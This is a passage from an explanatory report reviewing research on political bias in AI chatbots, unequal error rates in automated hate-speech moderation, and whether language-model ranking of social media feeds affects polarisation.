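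This is compatible with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that a conservative label moved models to the right, because their label described the user, while this one described the party that proposed a motion. A model can move to the right for a conservative user and still be less likely to support a motion because a conservative party wrote it. All the models that voted on the motions are small or old, so it is uncertain how far current models do this.

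### Writing tasks in a Swedish election

People ask chatbots to write more often than to vote. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), conducted before Sweden's September 2026 election, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. Human coders had not finished checking those labels when the results were published.

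*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) identifies Grok as the exception. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even Grok was about as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, the main centre-right party, but it differed from the other models on particular issues. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.5 and the others +0.8.

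The scoring partly explains why most models appear to sit in the middle. Each party's position on a proposal was scored −2, −1, +1 or +2, never zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would always score zero, putting it 1 point from a party that agreed or disagreed and 2 points from a party that completely agreed or disagreed. It would therefore appear closest to whichever party had chosen the milder answers most often, whether left or right. This matters most for GPT, which usually wrote neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals.

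The models also tended to support whatever they were writing about. With neutral prompts, none of them mostly opposed any proposal. The other five models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.8), although the two proposals have opposing aims. The prompts may be one reason, since the example Bruinsma and colleagues give of a neutral prompt asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. A model that follows such prompts on every topic will support some left-wing and some right-wing proposals and end up near the centre without being balanced on any of them.

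This tendency doesn't explain Grok's answers about gender, because Grok opposed one proposal and strongly supported the other. Those answers fit a conservative position on the issue.

The models usually took the side given in the prompt. They supported the proposal in 83–93% of responses when the prompt described it as a good idea, and opposed it in 97–99% when the prompt described it as a bad one. A user who wants a one-sided speech can usually get one from any of these models, so their defaults matter most to people who haven't decided what to argue.

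### One-sided answers to American questions

A Washington Post analysis published in June 2026 gave a very different impression. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the newspaper asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
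|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning answers far more often than right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left overall. On transgender rights, though, it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched the public stance of Elon Musk, whose company develops it. The Decoder suggests someone deliberately changed Grok's answers on certain topics. Grok also diverged on gender in the Swedish results, which is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't show who or what caused the divergence.

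GPT was the most balanced model in the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues but the most one-sided in the Washington Post's analysis. The two studies used different versions of GPT and measured different things. Bruinsma and colleagues checked whether a text supported a proposal from the left or the right, while the newspaper checked which side's arguments appeared in an answer. A model could write balanced essays about Swedish taxes and still give a short, one-sided reply when someone asks about the death penalty.

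The choice of questions has a large effect too. In one question, the Washington Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The other five answers count as left-leaning under the newspaper's rules, but many conservatives would have given the same answer. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer may just be accurate. The analysis is better evidence of differences in how often the models present both sides than of exactly how far left each one leans.

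Whether a model appears left-wing or centrist also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, every model came closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Sweden has eight parties in parliament and more support for taxes and public services, so a model with the same views could be in the middle there and on the left in the United States.

These audits measure something somewhat different from a paired-prompt test, because a model can help each side equally on request and still present one side's arguments when the user has asked for neither. Claude models scored well on Anthropic's paired-prompt test, but Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in answer to only 57% of the Washington Post's questions.

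Chatbots' political lean doesn't seem to follow changes of government closely. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

### ChatGPT in users' own accounts

Audits usually send each question to a model with no conversation history, but in real use ChatGPT may remember a person's job, worries and earlier questions. Researchers at Princeton University tested whether this memory changes ChatGPT's answers in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

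The researchers had to ask each question twice in each setting because ChatGPT's answer changes each time. Some difference between an answer with memory and one without would appear by chance, so they subtracted the usual difference between two answers given in the same setting. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting produced it.

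With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the judges' scale. Answers to a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would therefore be about 0.16 points further apart than with memory off. The average shift is tiny for any one answer, but it can include many answers that hardly changed and a few that changed a lot. In one published example, ChatGPT's answer to a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was democracy moved from 0 without memory to −3 with it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

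These shifts are far smaller than those Törnberg and Schimmel found, probably partly because the methods differed. Their askers stated their politics just before a multiple-choice question. The Princeton users' politics came through old conversations, if at all, and ChatGPT could answer at any length. The Algorithms+Elections Project may also have underestimated total personalisation, since a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But not every change is sycophancy, since someone who often discusses prescription prices may get an answer that says more about prices because they are relevant, and that could favour one candidate.

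The analysis is preliminary and covers one product over four days, but it is the only one of these audits to use real people's accounts. It suggests that everyday personalisation changes political answers much less than an explicit declaration does. It does not show whether such changes affect what users believe.

### One perspective or several

If different models had different viewpoints, a developer could use several as a panel of annotators. The three small models that labelled news articles for Muscato and colleagues all agreed on only 11% of the articles, but this is weak evidence of different viewpoints because agreement was no higher than chance would produce. If each model had assigned its labels at random in the proportions it actually used, all three would have marked 0.37 × 0.50 × 0.69, or about 13% of articles, as in favour of the claim, and about another 1% as against it.

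Models with distinct but stable viewpoints should still agree about articles whose stance is obvious. These three models agreed no more often than chance would predict, which suggests that at least some of them were not reliably detecting the stance. Their disagreement is therefore little evidence that they held different perspectives. The human annotators of the same collection also disagreed often, but they did better, with a kappa of 0.35.

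Larger models resemble each other much more. In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other models, and Grok averaged 0.63. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models ranked all 107 proposals in the same order of support. Some of that similarity may come from a shared tendency to support proposals that sound reasonable. But the similarity still fits ECNL's concern about uniformity better than the idea that each company's model has its own politics.

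Current systems are better described as having a shared default than a single perspective. Most models give answers to the left of the American centre when asked about American politics by users who give no hint of their own views. This default is weaker or harder to detect in longer writing tasks and in other countries, and Grok departs from it on some issues. Models can also abandon it quickly when users say who they are or which side they want.

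A moderation system usually receives a post and a policy, with no user explaining their politics, so the model's default viewpoint may affect its decisions more than it would in conversation. The model could still infer the author's politics from the post's wording.

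## Whether one viewpoint leads to unequal moderation

Much of the early evidence of unequal moderation concerns African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, trained a classifier on each collection, and compared the classifiers' errors on African American English with those on "white-aligned" English.

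| Errors on test tweets | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: classified as offensive, but crowdworkers chose another label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: classified as harmless, but crowdworkers chose offensive or hateful | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: classified as abusive, but crowdworkers chose another label | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: classified as harmless, but crowdworkers chose abusive, hateful or spam | 4.2% | 30.5% |

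The classifiers were too strict with one dialect and too lenient with the other. The 46.3% figure probably overstates how many harmless tweets were affected, because the "other" labels include hate speech.

The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, yet its overall accuracy was higher on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on those in white-aligned English (87.5%). Crowdworkers had labelled most of the tweets in African American English as offensive, so the classifier had few chances to flag an inoffensive one. Since it got only 5.7% of all these tweets wrong, the inoffensive ones can't have made up more than about 12% of the total (5.7/46.3).

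These error rates measure disagreement with the crowdworkers' labels, which may also be unfair to the dialect. The more a tweet's words suggested African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger (0.35). But the smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, so its tweets weren't typical of either dialect.

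Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on other tweets. The one trained on the smaller collection labelled 38.7% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 18.5% in white-aligned English. Among users who had reported their race, it flagged 20.0% of tweets by Black users and 13.5% by white users, a narrower gap. These flag rates show unfairness only if the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers assumed. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter collections.

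Annotators labelled fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when they had more context. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. With no extra information, workers said yes for 42.5% of the tweets in this dialect. This fell to 33.1% when the task pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result suggests that some of the original labels came from missing context rather than a settled view.

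### What annotators' attitudes predict

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether annotators' beliefs affect their labels. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five hostile to Black people, five in African American English and five containing swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for free speech and attachment to tradition.

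Annotators' attitudes strongly predicted how they judged the hostile posts. Those who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist, and this correlation (−0.57) accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Conservatives also rated the posts as less racist (−0.44), while people who believed that hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). The annotator's own race mattered less. Black annotators found the posts somewhat more offensive than white annotators did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they rated them.

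For posts in African American English, the links were much weaker. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with their ratings of racism, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. This complicates the evidence that Röttger and colleagues cite, in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic, but the result is based on only five posts, too few to settle the question.

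In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swearing or slurs. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and the difference was larger for posts containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that rates how toxic a comment is. On posts hostile to Black people, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that the tool had learned the first group's standard.

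### Audits of commercial services and language models

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. The table shows the services' error rates on two sets of human-written posts, one made up of short posts with mostly explicit hate and the other focused on stereotypes and implied insults.

| Service | Explicit set: harmless posts flagged | Explicit set: hateful posts missed | Implicit set: harmless posts flagged | Implicit set: hateful posts missed |
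|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

A platform can reduce false alarms by raising the cutoff for flagging a post, but it will then miss more hate.

Some groups fared much worse than others. A third dataset used by Hartmann and colleagues, made up partly of machine-written text, included 400 comments about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of them, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its highest false-positive rate for any group was 99%.

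For most groups, Hartmann and colleagues report AUC instead of error rates. AUC is the probability that a service scores a randomly chosen hateful comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would produce 50%. In the partly machine-written dataset, OpenAI's service had an AUC of between 82% and 93% for all eight groups tested. Google's ranged from 76% for comments about women to 41% for comments about disabled people, which is worse than guessing. The figures don't describe each group's comments alone, because the researchers used a version of AUC that mixes them with a sample from the whole dataset.

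A service might also do badly on comments about one group because those comments are harder to judge. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for the group in each sentence. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" got a toxicity score of 0.42, and "Being Christian is fun" got 0.36. The word "gay" had an especially large effect, raising scores by an average of 0.24 compared with the word for the majority group. However, words for Asian and Latino people often produced lower scores than "white". That may protect harmless posts about these groups, but it could also lead a service to miss hate against them.

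The datasets' labels are also sometimes wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 928 supposed false positives and judged some of the posts to be hateful (from about 2% for Microsoft to 13% for Perspective). They were unsure about others. Xu and Jurgens also point out that most fairness evaluations describe differences between groups without establishing which are acceptable.

Companies have probably changed these services since 2024. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs is more recent, from November 2026, but it too used mostly older models. Across all three slurs, the nine systems' agreement with the communities' majority labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for posts containing the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance and the highest kappa was 0.04.

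Accuracy was misleading here too. By the communities' majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a system that labelled every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two of the audited systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a downloadable moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

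Two features of the test make these results look worse than they might otherwise. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check chatbot conversations, so an isolated social media post is an unusual input. The community members were also told to assume that the post's author belonged to the group, while moderation tools that received only the post lacked this information, as they often would on a real platform.

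Automated filters also tend to confuse swearing with hate. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that AutoMod, the filter on the streaming site Twitch, had a low false-positive rate overall. Most of the false positives came from one dataset, and nearly 73% of those contained profanity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, people with more traditional values found posts with swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). A filter that treats profanity as a sign of hate is therefore closer to their standard, whether or not its developers intended this.

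Moderation can also be unequal between languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much platforms could reduce exposure to hate speech with the numbers of moderators they report. Moderation reduced exposure meaningfully in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". Full automation would not solve the problem, because in every language it would either remove a lot of acceptable content or miss a substantial share of the hate speech.

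### Giving a moderator a political viewpoint

Many of these errors do not reflect a political viewpoint. People of any political view can see that "Being Muslim is fun" is not hateful, so a service that scores it as more toxic than the Christian version is probably relying on a crude association. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of viewpoint more directly by assigning political personas to six downloadable models, three that handled only text and three that could also interpret images.

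The researchers started with 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of people. Each model took the Political Compass Test in the role of each person. The test measures economic views from left to right and social views from authoritarian to libertarian, which gives a map with four corners. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme positions, 100 from each corner. They also selected 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far right, for a separate test on political hate. The models then used these personas to classify three sets of material:

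- 10,000 posts, some of them hateful towards groups such as Muslims, women or Black people
- 458 memes, some of them hateful
- 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all labelled hateful

The personas barely changed overall accuracy. On the 10,000 posts, Llama-3.1-70B was right 78.0% of the time with no persona and 78.3% on average with one. But the share of posts it flagged depended on the persona's politics:

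| Persona given to Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 31.5% |
| Authoritarian left | 78.1% | 34.7% |
| Libertarian right | 78.2% | 35.2% |
| Libertarian left | 77.9% | 36.7% |

The model flagged about 520 more posts with a libertarian-left persona than with an authoritarian-right one, yet its accuracy was only one percentage point lower. Other figures from Civelli and colleagues help to explain why. With the authoritarian-right persona, 51.1% of flagged posts (about 1,610 of 3,150) were hateful according to the dataset's labels, compared with 49.5% (about 1,817 of 3,670) with the libertarian-left persona. The extra flags therefore included roughly 207 correct decisions and 313 mistakes. The correct decisions offset most of the mistakes in the accuracy score, leaving a net loss of about 106 correct decisions in 10,000.

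The two personas are nearly equal in accuracy, so a company that looked only at accuracy would miss a difference that users would notice. With the libertarian-left persona, the model missed 17% of hateful posts, compared with 26% for the other persona, but it flagged 24% of harmless posts, compared with about 20%. People who want more protection from hate might prefer the libertarian-left persona, and people worried about wrongful removals might prefer the other.

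Five of the six models flagged the most material with the libertarian-left persona, but left-wing personas did not always lead to more flagging than right-wing ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged slightly fewer posts with an authoritarian-left persona (28.2%) than with an authoritarian-right one (29.1%).

Civelli and colleagues then used the 688 Reddit posts to test whether models were more likely to flag attacks on their persona's side. They compared left and right personas using odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that left personas were more likely to flag the posts and a ratio below 1 means that right personas were. With a left persona, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6% of the posts attacking liberals, for odds of 0.696/0.304 = 2.29. With a right persona, it flagged 51.0%, for odds of 0.510/0.490 = 1.04. The odds ratio is 2.29/1.04, or about 2.2.

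| Target of the hate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The smallest model flagged more hate of every kind when it had a left persona. The two larger models instead flagged more hate against the persona's own side. With a right persona, for example, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 75.9% of posts attacking right-wingers but only 41.4% of those attacking left-wingers. Both sets of personas judged the same posts, so differences in how extreme the posts were can't explain the odds ratios.

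The personas also disagreed more about political posts than about general ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, kappa between personas from the same corner was 0.88 on the 10,000 general posts and 0.58 on the political ones. It was 0.84 and 0.41 between personas from different corners. A test on ordinary hate speech could therefore miss most of the partisan effect.

Civelli and colleagues suggest that the defensive bias may grow with model size, but three models are weak evidence for this, and one of them comes from a different family. The test also had fewer than 100 political posts per target on average. Because all these posts counted as hateful, the test shows which hate a partisan moderator would miss, but not which harmless criticism it would wrongly remove. The posts are also categorised by whom they attack, not by who wrote them, so the results can't show whether conservatives or liberals would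 have more of their own posts removed.

The experiment shows how a slanted moderator would behave, but it does not show that the moderators platforms use are slanted. Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, which platforms are unlikely to put in a moderation prompt. Many chatbots give left-of-centre answers to political questions, but this does not establish that they moderate unequally, since a model may apply a different standard when it enforces a policy. A more direct test would compare how often a platform's actual system, with its usual prompt, flags equally severe attacks on each side.

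### Whether unequal errors become entrenched

Unequal errors would be more serious if they made later systems worse, which could happen when a platform trains its next classifier on labels from its current one. Having a large model reason about every post is slow and expensive, so companies have an incentive to use it to label examples for a smaller, faster classifier.

Suppose annotators wrongly label 10% of the harmless posts in a dialect as hateful. A classifier trained on these labels repeats all of their mistakes and also flags 10% of the remaining harmless posts. It is then wrong about

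10% + (0.1 × 90%) = 19%

of the harmless posts. If its labels train another classifier in the same way, the figure rises to 27%, and after one more round to 34%. New human labels would slow this down. If half of the labels in each later round came from annotators as accurate as the original ones, the error rate would level off at about 26%. A classifier that only copied its training labels would keep the bias at 10% without increasing it.

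Researchers have observed individual steps of this process. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found unequal error rates in classifiers trained on human labels. Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on model-made labels, and most of these classifiers gave only one answer. Neither group followed a moderation system through repeated retraining, so the growth in the example above is hypothetical.

A platform that notices the problem may be able to correct it. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma, a moderation model, stating that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had mostly become more lenient overall. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would probably miss more real abuse. In this audit,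 WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 offered no comparable way to change their decisions through the prompt.

Another concern is that many platforms may rely on the same few models. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one company may not be a serious wrong, but becomes one when the same system shuts a person out of opportunities across a whole sector. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who all use one algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Both arguments are mainly about decisions such as hiring, but similar reasoning applies to moderation.

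If five platforms each wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts and make their mistakes independently, a harmless post uploaded to all five has a 0.001% (0.1⁵) chance of being removed from every one. If they all use the same model with the same policy and cutoff, the chance is 10%. Both cases average half a wrongful removal per post. With a shared model, more harmless posts stay up everywhere, 90% compared with 59% (0.9⁵) when errors are independent, but the other 10% are removed from all five platforms. If the model wrongly flags someone's dialect, that person will also have harmless posts removed repeatedly.

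Many organisations share moderation tools. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. But the services they tested differed in their mistakes. In the test set for implied hate, Google's service flagged 50.3% of the harmless posts and OpenAI's flagged 9.0%. Chance and Chang similarly conclude that the treatment of a reclaimed slur depends heavily on which supplier a platform uses.

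*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) provides related evidence from outside moderation by testing how four models classified more than 6,000 news articles as left, centre or right. Most pairs of models made significantly different kinds of mistakes. On LGBT issues, for example, GPT more often placed articles too far to the right, while Gemini more often placed them too far to the left. Qwen and DeepSeek were much more alike, with no significant difference on three of the five topics. However, the comparison counts types of mistakes, so it doesn't show whether two models misclassified the same articles, which is what matters to someone whose post has been removed.

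Models can also disagree about individual posts and still treat the same group badly. Almost all the systems that Chance and Chang tested did worst on the n-word, and several of the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested relied on words such as "gay" when they wrongly flagged posts. If platforms used different suppliers, a post would be less likely to be removed everywhere, but members of an affected group could still lose too many posts on every platform. These audits support the concern about shared tendencies, but they do not show how often people are shut out everywhere, because none of them followed the same speakers across platforms.

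Finally, people may leave or post less after wrongful removals, which would change the data available for later training. Heung and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, linked the wrongful removal of disability-related content to self-censorship and withdrawal from platforms. However, the claim that this affects later classifiers still rests on modelling.

Suppose a platform has 500 harmless posts containing the word "gay", mostly by gay users, and 500 hateful ones. If some users leave and the number of harmless posts falls to 300, the hateful share of posts containing the word rises from 50% to 62.5% (500/800). A classifier trained on the later posts would be more likely to treat the word itself as a sign of hate. Existing datasets can be far more imbalanced. In the explicit set that Hartmann and colleagues used, 97% of the sentences they selected for words such as "Muslim" or "Islam"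 were labelled hateful. That imbalance may have come from the way researchers collected the posts, so it doesn't show that users left.

A platform can't prevent this just by removing fewer posts. Hartmann and colleagues note that people also lose trust in a platform, and may abandon it, when hate against them stays up. If a classifier can't tell a group's own speech from attacks on it, a stricter cutoff will remove more of its members' posts, and a more lenient one will leave up more abuse of them.

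## Whether AI moderation and ranking increase polarisation

A moderation system can treat people unfairly without making them more hostile to each other. AI moderation or ranking increases polarisation only if it selects or removes posts differently from the method that would otherwise be used, and people see a different mix of posts as a result. That mix must also change their views or their feelings about the other side. People may then start posting different things, which changes the mix again.

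There is direct evidence for each step by which ranking could increase polarisation, but it comes from different systems. Simulations show which posts language models pick, and field experiments show that changing real feeds can change people's feelings or policy views. None of these studies measures how a language model's own preferences affect the people who see the posts it picks. For removals, there is evidence about which posts are removed and some about how users react, but very little about whether their political attitudes change.

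### Which posts language models pick

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested the first link. They gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash random sets of 100 posts from Twitter, Bluesky or Reddit and asked each model to pick ten. Their six prompts were a plain "Rank these posts" and five requests for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, attract engagement, inform people or start a debate. They ran each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt 100 times. The models considered 540,000 posts (54 × 100 × 100) and picked 54,000, although Pagan and colleagues describe the larger figure as the number of selections.

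Every post had a "polarisation score" from 0 to 1. In most combinations, the posts that the models picked scored higher on average than the posts on offer. The average gap was 0.23 with the debate prompt, 0.21 with the plain prompt, 0.16 with the engagement prompt and 0.15 with the information prompt. A developer who gives a model no goal therefore still gets a strong preference for posts with higher scores.

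It is doubtful that this preference is for polarising posts, because the scores closely follow how much of each platform's content is about news:

| Platform | Average polarisation score | Posts about news and social concern |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.45 | 44.6% |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 77.5% |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 82.3% |

Pagan and colleagues say both columns come from the same model, which its developers built to sort tweets by topic. If the polarisation score is largely that model's confidence that a post is about news, the columns would match in this way. The two measures also move together. On Twitter, the debate prompt raised the average score by 0.41 and the share of news posts by 42 percentage points. The prompt for informative posts raised them by 0.23 and 19 points. The general-audience prompt left the score unchanged and lowered the news share by 4 points.

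A calm budget report and an insult aimed at the other party's voters could both count as news. Reddit posts had an average polarisation score of 0.82, but only 2.4% of them were highly controversial by a separate measure that Pagan and colleagues mention. It is safer to conclude that the models favour news over posts about daily life, whose share fell the most on Twitter.

The toxicity results are easier to interpret because they come from a different tool. Toxicity, also on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.095 higher among the picked posts when the prompt asked for engagement and 0.087 lower when it asked for information. Averaged over all the prompts, it hardly changed. These models don't seem to pick more hostile posts by default, but they may do so if a company prompts them to maximise engagement.

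Pagan and colleagues also found that the models favoured left-leaning authors on Twitter. On average, these authors wrote 17.9% of the posts the models could choose from and about 27% of the posts they picked. The share from right-leaning authors fell from 43.4% to about 39%. Right-leaning authors therefore still supplied more of the picks than left-leaning ones, although Pagan and colleagues write that the models invert the platform's political composition.

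The models received only the text of each post, cut off at 200 characters, so they had no direct information about its author. Their tendency to favour news may explain part of the gap. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points with the debate prompt and 14.4 with the plain one, the two prompts that most increased the share of news. They gained nothing with the prompt for viral posts, which reduced the share of news. This pattern would arise if the left-leaning authors in the sample wrote more about public affairs.

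The Twitter posts came from only 279 people, and two small language models estimated each person's politics from their profile and posts. The two models assigned the same leaning to 63% of these people, or about 177. A few people who posted often and whose posts the models favoured could therefore account for much of the gap.

Pagan and colleagues compared the models' picks with a random draw, which would be a problem even if the score were reliable. Platforms don't choose posts at random, and the algorithm a language model replaces may favour divisive posts even more than the model does. Real ranking systems also use likes, replies and each user's history, which the simulation left out.

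### Changing the mix in real feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased treatment of politicised facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

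For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. For others, it added extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Control groups kept their normal feeds. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings about the opposing party on the usual 0 to 100 scale.

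| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, compared with controls | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each effect is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the effects are in opposite directions, as expected, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are less likely to have answered to please the researchers. The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*,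 also reports a shift of about two points in each direction, with no detectable difference between the parties.

The two effects are similar in size, even though the feeds changed by different amounts. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention, so cutting them by 91% removes roughly ten posts in every hundred, while increasing them by 23% adds only two or three. The added posts may have had more influence because they agreed with the participant's own politics, or the similarity may be a coincidence. The experiment therefore can't show how much warmer users would feel if a platform removed a given number of hostile posts.

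The study shows that a language model can raise or lower affective polarisation by reordering a feed, depending on the researchers' instructions. The model applied the researchers' list of eight features, not its own preferences, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary AI-ranked feed divides people. The list is also a single standard for judging political speech, and some people would dispute items such as opposition to bipartisanship, but applying it to everyone moved both parties' supporters in the same direction.

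### A larger and longer test

The closest thing to a replication is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. Between September 2024 and February 2025, it randomly assigned 9,386 American users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. All five used language-model classifiers to find posts that might reduce hostility. Two moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. A third added posts that defied political stereotypes, and a fourth added posts that a model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

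Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. In the longer experiment, participants also cooled towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other side must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees.

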